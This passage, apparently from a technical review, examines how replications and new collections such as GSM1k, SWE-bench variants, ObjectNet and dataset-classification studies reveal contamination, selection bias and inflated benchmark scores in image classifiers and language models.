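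The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. Engstrom and colleagues estimate the ImageNet slope at 1.13 before correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it, so it is no longer clear that later classifiers lose less accuracy than earlier ones. Nor is it clear that they lose more, but the interval includes a slope of 0.92, at which 8% of each gain on the old images would not carry over to the new ones.

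Tuning and further bias in the votes could each account for some of the remaining 3.6 points. Some workers select more images of every kind than others, which adds noise that the correction leaves out. The ImageNet images have also passed two votes several years apart, while the new images have passed only one. If workers' standards changed between the votes, the ImageNet images meet both standards and may therefore be easier.

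### New arithmetic problems

Contamination is the main rival explanation when a language model does worse on new questions. Developers train these models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. One is GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for contamination with a replication called GSM1k. Annotators working for Scale AI wrote the problems without help from a language model. Each annotator saw three GSM8k problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. A second person then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. The team also dropped some problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k.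 Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

The team tested both sets on people, which gives some assurance that the new problems in GSM1k were no harder than those in GSM8k. Annotators who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In another test, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k.

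The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points. Chance can move a score on 1,205 problems by up to about three points either way, so a drop of a point or two means little. But almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both sets, as did many weaker models. In the ImageNet replication, by contrast, every classifier lost a similar amount. A change in the items would probably hurt most models, so the uneven drop on GSM1k suggests differences in how developers trained or chose their models.

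Zhang and colleagues looked for more direct signs of contamination by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36. The Llemma models lost almost no accuracy, even though their public training data included a few GSM8k problems. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with feedback on its reasoning steps, lost a lot of accuracy but did not assign the test text an especially high probability. The team suggests that some developers gathered training data resembling the benchmark, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it. Either could inflate a score even if the training data contained no test problems.

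Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

### Fresh coding tasks

The drops in coding are much larger and harder to explain. SWE-bench consists of GitHub issues from 12 Python projects, and its grader runs the tests that came with the developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025, which produced 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. The agent OpenHands, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same settings on both benchmarks, solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the new tasks.

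In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) ran every model five times with identical instructions on fresh tasks from March and April 2025. The scores of seven open models dropped by varying amounts.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
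| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% |

The models rank in nearly the same order on both sets, but the gaps between them are smaller on the fresh tasks. The best model on SWE-bench Verified leads the worst by 35 points there and by only 18 on the fresh tasks. The slope is therefore about one half, as the overfitting hypothesis predicts, whereas the image replications found no such slope.

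Broken tasks could produce the same pattern, though. If 40% of the fresh tasks were impossible, every model's score would shrink to 60% of what it would otherwise be, and the strongest models would lose the most points. The fresh scores in the table are between 54% and 82% of the old ones. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that their automatic pipeline may let in tasks that nobody could solve from the issue alone, which can lower scores. Such faults are common in this kind of benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks in a benchmark designed as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, repaired 391 and discarded 89.

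There is also good evidence that models have seen the old tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces a newer coding benchmark, cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which leading models reproduced the official SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from elsewhere. It also cites OpenAI's finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact problem details for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Neither finding measures how many points models gain this way.

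Zhang, He and colleagues tested whether familiarity with the original projects helped their agent. It solved 23.0% of the 216 new tasks from projects already in SWE-bench and 18.9% of the new tasks from other projects. They take this as a sign of overfitting, but with so few tasks from the original projects, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. Even on the new tasks from the original projects, the agent scored 20 points lower than on SWE-bench Verified, so the change of projects explains little of the drop.

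Most of the 24-point drop must come from contamination, tuning, or a difference in the tasks, and selection may well have made the tasks different. People had screened SWE-bench Verified for clarity and fairness, while an automatic pipeline chose the new tasks. The agent solved 48% of the new tasks whose official fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files, so a modest shift towards larger fixes would lower the score even for an agent that had never seen the old tasks. The drop is therefore better read as the combined effect of these causes than as a measure of contamination. Having programmers attempt both sets, as people did for GSM1k, would help to separate the causes.

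These results also describe models from early 2025. Leading systems have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified, so a new comparison with it would show little difference between them.

### What a faithful copy inherits

A perfect replication would reproduce the original benchmark's selection bias. The hypothetical agent that succeeds with 54% of real requests but scores 76% on its benchmark would score about 76% again on new tasks chosen in the same way. This agreement would rule out substantial contamination or tuning, but both scores would still overstate the agent's success rate on real requests by about 22 points.

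The real replications also can't measure performance on the kinds of cases they exclude. ImageNet-V2 contains only images uploaded to Flickr. Every GSM1k problem, like those in GSM8k, is complete and has a positive whole number as its answer, so a model's score can't show how often it handles a question that leaves out a necessary fact.

*Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) kept most of SWE-bench's method but drew on different kinds of projects. One of its two benchmarks uses applications, whereas SWE-bench uses only libraries, which are packages of code for other programs to build on. The other covers 366 mostly less popular projects. Its typical project has 365 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, compared with about 16,000 in SWE-bench. The issues in the new benchmarks had poorer descriptions, the official fixes changed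 two to four times as many files and lines, and agents' success rates were up to 40% lower. Vergopoulos and colleagues also report statistically significant signs of contamination, so the choice of projects may not account for the whole difference.

The benchmarks with a wider sampling frame still use SWE-bench's main filters. A task needs a written issue and a fix that the project accepted, and at least one test has to fail before the fix and pass after it. Neither these benchmarks nor the refreshed versions of SWE-bench can show how agents do on work that doesn't meet those conditions.

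## Controlled photography: ObjectNet and the drop in accuracy

For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues paid people to take the kinds of pictures that rarely appear on the web. They chose the room, the object's pose and the camera angle at random so that the photographers' habits would not determine them.

### How workers took the photographs

The ObjectNet team listed 420 common household objects and removed 107. Some were hard to move, such as beds, some raised safety or privacy problems, and some were too rare, such as golf clubs. The team also removed armbands because workers could not agree on what they are. Of the 313 remaining classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet.

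Workers hired through Mechanical Turk each saw ten object names and picked something they had at home, or asked for ten more. The software offered common objects less often to keep them from dominating the collection. It then randomly chose a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations, and one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). An animation on the worker's phone showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required pose. The box stayed on the camera screen as a guide, and workers could match it to within about 20 degrees.

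Random draws remove clues that a classifier can use in web photographs. If nearly every teapot picture shows a kitchen, the kitchen helps to identify the teapot, but in ObjectNet a teapot is as likely to be in a bedroom. Pose still depends partly on the object, because some objects are hard to balance at odd angles.

Workers read a description of one to four words and saw no example photograph. A picture of a typical teapot might have led them to fetch a typical teapot, reducing the variety within the class. The only exceptions were forks and spoons, for which the team showed workers a rough sketch because people disagreed so much about which side of a fork is the front.

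The people who checked ObjectNet's photographs were told to reject one only if it clearly broke the rules. A strict check would have removed hard pictures, as the ImageNet vote did. ImageNet's checkers had little to go on except the picture, but Barbu and colleagues could also look at a worker's other photographs. They found that workers either did the task almost perfectly or got nearly everything wrong, so a confusing photograph from a reliable worker probably shows the right object.

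In all, 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and 50,000 remained after checking. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids tuning a model on the images.

### The drop and its causes

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). On the 113 classes that the two datasets share, both top-1 and top-5 accuracy were 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The top-1 drop is about three to four times the one on ImageNet-V2. Later classifiers did better on both datasets, but the gap did not shrink. Yet ObjectNet's photographs are easy in some ways, since the object is usually near the centre and seldom hidden. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects correctly about 95% of the time.

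To find out what caused the drop, the team looked at ResNet-152, a classifier from 2016 that got 29% of the ObjectNet pictures right. For each class, they ranked the four rooms by the classifier's accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank across classes. They did the same for rotations and viewpoints. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. They conclude that the three together account for much of the drop, and report that accuracy mostly recovers when only the better conditions are kept.

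This ranking exaggerates the gaps. A class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. Even if the room made no difference, one of the four would come out best by chance. For a classifier with 29% accuracy, the best room would beat the worst by roughly 12 to 15 points on average, and the best of three viewpoints would beat the worst by 9 or 10. Chance could therefore explain most of the reported gap between rooms and more than half of the gap between viewpoints. Rotations have the same problem, since some have very few photographs in a class. Choosing the better conditions by their accuracy and then measuring accuracy on the same photographs also exaggerates the recovery. Ranking the conditions on half of the photographs and measuring accuracy on the other half would avoid this.

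Barbu and colleagues also made a one-time exception to their own licence and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet photographs.

| Photographs per class used in retraining | Accuracy, classes shared with ImageNet | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | not applicable |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

They compare these gains with a survey of 11 other datasets, where eight pictures per class raised accuracy by about 37 points. They argue that a few examples should have helped much more if ObjectNet were hard only because its photographs look unfamiliar. But the comparison is uneven, because the gains in the survey seem to start from classifiers that had seen one picture of each new class, while ResNet-152 had already learned the shared classes from ImageNet and had less to gain from the first few examples. The low scores on all 313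 classes support the argument better, but they come from retraining one layer, which leaves the visual features learned from ImageNet unchanged. The experiment shows that those features separate the objects poorly, but it doesn't show whether the whole network could learn better ones.

### Cropping to the object

ObjectNet accepts only one answer for each photograph, even when the photograph shows several objects, such as a banana on a bed. Borji (2021) argues in *Contemplating real-world object classification* that classifiers trained on pictures of single objects should not have to deal with such scenes. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and ran six classifiers, three of which Barbu and colleagues had also tested, on the contents of the boxes.

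His abstract gives two figures for the improvement, 20 to 30% and 10 to 15%, measured from different baselines. With his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the whole photographs. It was only 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores for whole photographs, because his own scores for them were lower than the published ones. He suggests the original team may have used *test-time augmentation*, which combines a classifier's answers to several altered copies of a picture. An earlier version of the study, *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), gives "10–15%" in its abstract and "about 10%" in its text for the same comparison. The abstracts describe the improvement as a share of the "performance loss", but the text and graphs show that the figures are points of accuracy.

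Subtracting 10 to 15 points from a drop of 40 to 45 leaves a gap of 25 to 35. Borji estimates that the remaining gap is at least 15 points. His estimate assumes that cropping would add as much as 30 points to the best published scores, which he could not test without the original code. It is unclear whether framing accounts for most of the published drop, but both estimates leave a large gap after cropping.

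Cropping ObjectNet's photographs to the labelled object recovers part of the lost accuracy. Whether that part of the drop is a fault in ObjectNet depends on the classifier's answer and its intended use. If a photograph shows a banana on a bed, it is unfair to mark "bed" wrong. But if someone points a phone at a banana across the room and the app cannot pick it out, that is a real failure. Web photographers tend to fill the frame with their subject, so a web-sourced collection hides this failure. In Borji's tests, classifiers recognised 27% of the bananas in whole photographs and 70% when the photographs were cropped to the banana.

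Object detectors, which find and name each object in a scene, provide a further check because they are trained on cluttered pictures. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, ran two detectors on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs and measured their *average precision*, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. One detector's score fell from 51.2 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, to 23.9 on ObjectNet, and the other's fell from 49.1 to 20.3. Nearly all the ObjectNet objects count as large by COCO's standards, and large objects are the easiest to detect. On large objects alone, the scores fell further, from about 65 on COCO to 25 and 22 on ObjectNet. But Borji marked only one object in each photograph, so the detectors may have lost points for correctly finding others. The result suggests that clutter was not the only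 problem, but the size of the fall is unreliable.

While drawing the boxes, Borji also found some wrong labels, a result of permissive checking. Other photographs were correctly labelled but very hard to recognise. Some objects were covered by hands, others were in dim light, and a container of pet food was identifiable only from the writing on it. He does not count these cases. The human annotators' 95% accuracy suggests that such images explain only a small part of the drop, although naming everything in a scene is more forgiving than picking the one labelled object.

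### The same object from eight angles

ObjectNet mostly compares different chairs in different homes, so it cannot isolate the effect of turning a chair around. Laboratory collections can isolate it because they contain many pictures of each object. ALOI, for example, has 72 pictures of each of 1,000 objects. But most such collections are small or cover few of ImageNet's classes. The largest one listed in *OOWL500* (Leung, Ho and colleagues, 2021) has more than 20 million pictures, all of toy vehicles.

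For their own collection, Leung and colleagues programmed a cheap drone to circle an object and take 30 pictures every 45 degrees. They photographed 500 everyday objects in 25 classes this way, with even lighting and green screens on all sides, and cropped the pictures to the object. They then fine-tuned three kinds of ImageNet-trained classifier on ImageNet pictures of the 23 classes that both collections share. The classifiers averaged 79% accuracy on ImageNet and 33% on the drone pictures. People scored 88% on ImageNet and 87% on the drone pictures, with three workers voting on each picture.

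This drop could have several causes, since the drone pictures are also blurrier than web photographs and have an odd background. A second experiment isolated the effect of the angle. The team took a picture that a classifier had got right, from the angle at which classifiers did best on that class, and replaced it with another picture of the same object. If the new picture came from the same stop, the classifiers were right 80 to 90% of the time. If it came from another angle, accuracy was much lower, and at the worst angle it was more than 50 points lower than at the best. The object, lamps and screens stayed the same. Some fall was inevitable because the classifier had got every starting picture right, but the swaps at the same stop show that this effect and camera shake together lowered accuracy by only 10 to 20 points. This experiment is clearer evidence than ObjectNet's ranking of conditions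 that classifiers depend on familiar views.

The networks could learn the unfamiliar views. After further training on drone pictures, they scored 77% on the drone collection. Training on both drone and ImageNet pictures gave 78% on the drone collection and 76% on ImageNet. The benefit extended to other styles of picture. On ALOI, which neither group of classifiers had trained on, those tuned on drone pictures scored 71%, against 55% for those tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet's photographs had apparently covered too few sides of each object.

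### From random poses to use in a home

A drop of 40 points on random poses may overstate the drop in use, because most chairs in most homes are upright. For example, a hypothetical classifier might recognise 75% of objects in their usual pose and 25% in any other. Its score could then range from 25% to 75% across collections that differ only in how often the usual pose occurs.

| Collection | Objects in their usual pose | Accuracy |
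|---|---|---|
| Web photographs | 95% | 72.5% |
| A user's own pictures | 85% | 67.5% |
| Randomly posed photographs | 10% | 30% |

Here the controlled collection scores 42.5 points below the web photographs, a gap similar to ObjectNet's, but the web score overstates the accuracy the user would get by only 5 points. The covariance in the identity is negative because random posing makes rare, difficult cases far more likely to be included than common, easy ones. For a robot that tidies up after children, unusual poses might be much more common and the web score much further off.

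Randomisation shows that accuracy depends on the setting, but the size of the bias also depends on how often each setting occurs in practice. Barbu and colleagues recorded the intended room, rotation and viewpoint of every photograph, so researchers could reweight the results to match a particular use. They would first need to know how often each setting occurs in that use, such as how often a chair appears on its side.

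The true score for a household app may lie between its ImageNet score and its ObjectNet score, but even the ObjectNet score could be too high if classifiers do worse on the cases ObjectNet leaves out. It excludes large furniture, things fixed to the wall, dangerous objects and everything outdoors. It also lacks many of the bad photographs a user might take, because workers had to confirm that the picture was not too blurry, and the objects are mostly in the centre.

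Barbu and colleagues discarded 48% of the photographs. The largest group, 23% of all the photographs, came from workers who did not have the object and photographed a picture of it on a screen. The team removed these because models classify them very easily. Removing them lowers the score, but keeping them would have put web images back into the dataset. Another 20% came from offices that employ many Mechanical Turk workers, where the same backgrounds would have recurred. About 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information, and some photographs fell into more than one group. Most of these removals enforce the design and do not select for difficulty, so they are a weaker objection to the study than the random poses and the limited choice of objects.

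### Models trained on larger web collections

All six of the original classifiers were trained on ImageNet, so their failures might reflect that training set more than image recognition in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models on ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and several other collections of unaltered images. Some of these models had been trained on far more images than the original six.

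A better model usually does better everywhere, so a higher ObjectNet score does not by itself show that a model depends less on typical settings. Taori and colleagues therefore use *effective robustness*, which is the accuracy a model has beyond what its ImageNet score predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is model $f$'s accuracy on ImageNet, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new collection, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy that ordinary models with the same ImageNet score usually reach on the new collection. For example, if ordinary models that score 80% on ImageNet usually score 40% on ObjectNet, a model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 46% on ObjectNet has an effective robustness of 6 points.

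Most models did almost no better than their ImageNet scores predicted. On a scale much like the probit scale, a straight line from ImageNet scores to ObjectNet scores explained 95% of the variation among ordinary models. These models therefore ranked in nearly the same order on both benchmarks, though their accuracy was much lower on ObjectNet. Methods designed to make models robust, such as training on distorted pictures, gave little or no benefit on collections like ObjectNet. Training on more data was the main exception, but its effect was small and unreliable. On ImageNet-V2, one of the best models dropped 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6, while another, trained on 300 million pictures, did slightly worse than its ImageNet score predicted.

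OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million web images and their captions. The model learns to match pictures with text, so it can choose among class names without training on ImageNet's labels. This is called *zero-shot* classification. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP models shrank the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and seven other test collections, including ObjectNet, by up to 75%. This figure is an average over the seven, so the improvement on ObjectNet alone may be smaller.

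Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that a small version of CLIP scored 63% on ImageNet and 44% on ObjectNet, a gap of 19 points. ResNet-152 had scored 29% on ObjectNet, with a gap of at least 40 points. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because CLIP's ImageNet score covers all 1,000 classes and ResNet-152's covers only those shared with ObjectNet. Still, the small CLIP model was much more accurate on ObjectNet, despite doing worse on ImageNet.

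Adapting CLIP to ImageNet removed some of this advantage. When OpenAI's researchers fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training pictures, accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet and also rose on ImageNet-V2, but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained CLIP from scratch on about 200 million web images, with and without ImageNet's training pictures. Adding those pictures raised the ImageNet score from 62.1% to 68.7%, while the ObjectNet score fell from 44.8% to 44.0%. Developers who tested these changes only on ImageNet, or on a replication of it, would have seen large improvements that did not extend to randomly posed objects.

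CLIP may do better simply because its huge training set contains pictures very like the test pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found some evidence for this. They used another CLIP model to measure how closely each test picture resembled its nearest match in a web training set. On a collection of sketches, accuracy was 35% for those without a close match and 69% for those with a near duplicate. But typical pictures may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match, so the close matches may not explain the higher accuracy.

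The team therefore retrained CLIP without the close matches. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image that resembled the test picture more closely. For ObjectNet, this removed 266,025 of about 201 million images, and accuracy went from 43.99% to 43.73%, a difference easily explained by chance. For the sketches, it removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. That was still far above the roughly 14% expected from a model trained only on ImageNet with CLIP's ImageNet score.

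This makes it unlikely that near copies explain CLIP's results on ObjectNet. Even before any were removed, the web images were hardly more similar to ObjectNet's photographs than ImageNet's images were. The experiment does not rule out a broader kind of resemblance, because the remaining images could still include many objects in unusual places, each a little less similar to a test picture than ImageNet's best match. Mayilvahanan and colleagues do not claim to have measured accuracy on wholly unfamiliar kinds of picture. Variety in the training data is a plausible reason for the smaller gap. If a model relies less on pose and background, the excess of typical poses and backgrounds on the web inflates its score less.

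These ObjectNet scores come from small CLIP models, so they cannot show how large the gap is for the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. Some of the tests that researchers now use instead of ObjectNet cannot show this either. *IronViT* (2026), which compares recent image models, measures zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and four variants: ImageNet-V2, a set of sketches, a set of artistic renditions, and a set of photographs that an older classifier got wrong. PE-Core and SigLIP2, two models that learn from images and text together, had the best averages. None of the four variants assigns rooms or poses at random, so a model could have a high average on them and still have a large gap on ObjectNet.

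A new test on ObjectNet would also have to deal with contamination, since the photographs have been public for years and web crawlers can collect them regardless of the licence. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around each picture so that people could recognise it in a training set. They also automated most of the collection process so that they could replace the photographs regularly. New photographs from other homes would show whether a current model had learned to recognise objects in unusual poses or had only seen the old pictures.

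## Surveys of image collections: how they differ and how easy they are

ObjectNet is a collection of new photographs, taken to find out what web photographs leave out. Comparing existing collections with one another takes less work. If a program can tell which of two collections a picture came from, at least one of them is not a fair sample of the everyday visual world, because nobody could tell pictures from two fair samples apart.

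### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 collections, including ImageNet and Tiny Images, and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection a picture came from. It correctly identified the source of 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

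Some of the collections had different purposes, such as street scenes or single objects, which made it easier to tell which one an image came from. But even with pictures from five collections cropped to show only a car, the classifier named the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

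Success at this game proves that collections differ, but not that the difference affects scores. A program could recognise every ObjectNet picture by its one-pixel red border, which has nothing to do with how hard the object is to name. The game also can't show which collection represents the visual world more accurately. Torralba and Efros point out that measuring this directly would require a sample of the real visual world, which would be another dataset and might have its own biases.

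### Training on one collection and testing on another

To see the effect on performance, they trained classifiers on each of six collections and tested them on all six. In one task, the classifier had to pick out the pictures that contained a car. Every test had 50 pictures with a car and 1,000 without. These are the average precision scores, out of 100, for three of the six classifiers:

| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
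|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 |

The six classifiers averaged 53.4 on the collection each was trained on and 27.5 on the others. The two easiest collections, Caltech-101 and MSRC, account for only part of this drop. Among the other four, the average still falls from about 39 to 23.

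Each row of the table gives one classifier's scores on different collections, so a gap between two scores can reflect how unfamiliar the pictures are, how difficult they are, or both. The PASCAL classifier did better on three other collections than on PASCAL, presumably because their pictures were easier. In a similar task with people instead of cars, the ImageNet classifier scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 76.7 on Caltech-101. Comparing scores within a column avoids this problem because the test pictures are the same. On ImageNet's pictures, the PASCAL classifier scored 13.5 points lower than the ImageNet classifier, but on PASCAL's pictures the two scored about the same.

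The choice of pictures without the object also affects a detector's score. For car detectors, Torralba and Efros kept each collection's cars but took the same number of regions without a car from all six collections instead of one. The score fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL, but rose from 60.5 to 65.2 for ImageNet. So the detectors had looked better on three of the collections because those collections had too few regions that were easy to mistake for cars.

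These scores are out of date, since the classifiers used hand-designed features that neural networks have replaced, but the method's limits still apply. A classifier's score on its own collection may overstate how well it will do elsewhere, but the method tests this on only five other datasets. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) tried to separate each dataset's peculiarities from the "visual world" by giving a model one set of weights for each dataset and another set that all the datasets shared. A bias common to every dataset would presumably end up in the shared weights.

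### The game with larger collections

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game of naming which collection an image came from, using three collections that developers use to train general-purpose models. YFCC has 100 million Flickr images, CC has 12 million captioned web images, and DataComp has a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. A neural network trained on a million images from each collection named the source of 84.7% of new images, while guessing would get 33.3% right. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

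The result did not depend on those three collections. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The four exceptions were the combinations that included both DataComp and LAION, which come from Common Crawl. Images from the same sampling frame were harder to tell apart, as one would expect if the frame affects which images a collection includes.

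A network can also memorise which training images belong to which collection, though this wouldn't help it with new images. To show what memorising looks like, Liu and He trained a network to tell apart three random sets of images from YFCC. It learned the labels of small sets perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. With more images or stronger random distortions, it could not learn the training labels. With real collections, however, more images and stronger distortions made the network more accurate on new images. At 10,000 images per collection, distortions raised its accuracy from 43% to 72%. The network must therefore have found patterns that run through each collection.

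Those patterns could come from how files were processed rather than from what the images show. Websites compress and process files in different ways, which leaves traces that people rarely notice. Liu and He tried to disrupt these traces by altering both the training and the test images. Accuracy was still 80% after strong colour changes, 78% after heavy blurring, 75% with added noise and 68% when they shrank the images to 32 pixels a side. They concluded that low-level traces were not the main explanation.

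### Traces of image size

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute that conclusion. They noticed that the collections differ in the original size of their images. Researchers resize the images to a standard 224 by 224 pixels before training, and resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Blur and noise may not remove these traces.

Their clearest evidence comes from artificial textures that depict nothing. They gave 1,000 textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, to three networks trained to tell YFCC, CC and DataComp apart. The networks assigned 75 to 83% of them to DataComp. For textures of 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the most common answer was CC, at 49 to 57%. In another test, shrinking real images to 112 pixels and enlarging them again lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%, which is still twice the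 chance level. Resizing removes genuine detail as well as traces, so the loss of traces does not explain the whole drop.

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose clustering as a way to measure differences in content alone. They ran the images through DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar outputs for different crops and colourings of one picture. A program then sorted the outputs into three groups without using any information about the images' sources. The groups agreed with the true sources for only 47% of images, even under the most favourable matching of groups to collections. The same method recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 82% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the collections differ in content far less than one would infer from the 84.7% figure.

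This weakens the earlier reading, because 84.7% can no longer be taken as a measure of how much the content differs. Memorisation is still ruled out, but low-level traces no longer are. The 47% is also a poor measure of how much the content differs, and is probably too low. Suppose two collections are each half dogs and half cars, but one shows everything from the front and the other from the side. Sorting the images into two groups would probably separate dogs from cars and match the sources no better than chance, even though the collections have no view in common. Camera angle is the kind of difference that changed accuracy on ObjectNet. Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried up to ten groups and found no closer match, but ten groups are still very coarse for pictures from the whole web.

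A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 outputs, this time with the sources as labels, was right 67% of the time. Traces account for some of that accuracy too, since a classifier of this kind could tell DataComp images from artificially sharpened copies of themselves 77% of the time. The collections do differ in content, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Among the images that clustering matched to the right source, CC's mostly showed people, clothing and interiors; DataComp's showed products, logos and text; and YFCC's showed landscapes, streets and vehicles.

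Low-level traces in images can inflate an ordinary benchmark score if they correlate with the correct answer. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, describe a network given only a blank-looking 20-by-20-pixel patch of background from each photograph in a face-recognition dataset. It gave the right answer about 88% of the time, while guessing would be right less than 4% of the time. Testing on photographs from the same dataset would not reveal the problem, because they have the same traces. Erukude and colleagues say such effects are much stronger in pictures taken under controlled conditions than in pictures from the web.

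### How long people need to see an image

*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measures an image's difficulty by how long people need to see it before they can name the object. The team included several of ObjectNet's makers.

They took 50 images of each of 50 household objects from ImageNet and another 50 of each from ObjectNet, and cropped them to the object. Each image appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for ten seconds. A scrambled pattern then replaced it to interrupt further visual processing, and the viewer chose one of 50 names with no time limit. After removing faulty images, the team had 200,382 judgements of 4,771 images from 2,647 online workers. Seven people saw each image at each duration, and nobody saw the same image twice. An image's *minimum viewing time* is the shortest duration at which most viewers named it correctly.

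Mayo and colleagues report that the two collections have very similar spreads of difficulty, with many easy images and few hard ones, and that easy images account for nearly 90% of measured performance. That figure depends on where one draws the line between easy and hard. The second column below shows the spread for 1,564 of the ImageNet images, calculated from percentages in their appendix. The other columns show the accuracy of ResNet-50 (an older convolutional network) and a large version of CLIP on each group of images.

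| Minimum viewing time | Share of ImageNet images | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 9% | 94% | 80% | 98% | 97% |
| 50 ms | 42% | 96% | 80% | 97% | 94% |
| 100 ms | 16% | 85% | 63% | 93% | 89% |
| 150 ms | 12% | 85% | 53% | 91% | 81% |
| 250 ms | 6% | 80% | 45% | 86% | 78% |
| 10 s | 15% | 65% | 27% | 72% | 70% |

People need no more than a twentieth of a second to recognise about half of these images. Both models do much worse on images that take people longer, which agrees with the finding of Recht and colleagues on selection frequency. In a laboratory check with 12 people and 200 images, viewers were nearly always right when they had ten seconds, so the slowest images are not simply mislabelled or impossible.

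How hard the images are for people doesn't explain why ResNet-50 does so badly on ObjectNet. When images are grouped by how quickly people recognise them, ResNet-50 scores 14 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet in the easiest group and 38 points lower in the hardest. CLIP's gap is never more than about 10 points. This is further evidence that people and older networks don't share one scale of difficulty. But part of ResNet-50's gap could come from an inflated ImageNet score. The team fine-tuned every model except CLIP on ImageNet's training and validation sets, and the ImageNet test images came from the validation set, so the networks may have trained on some of them.

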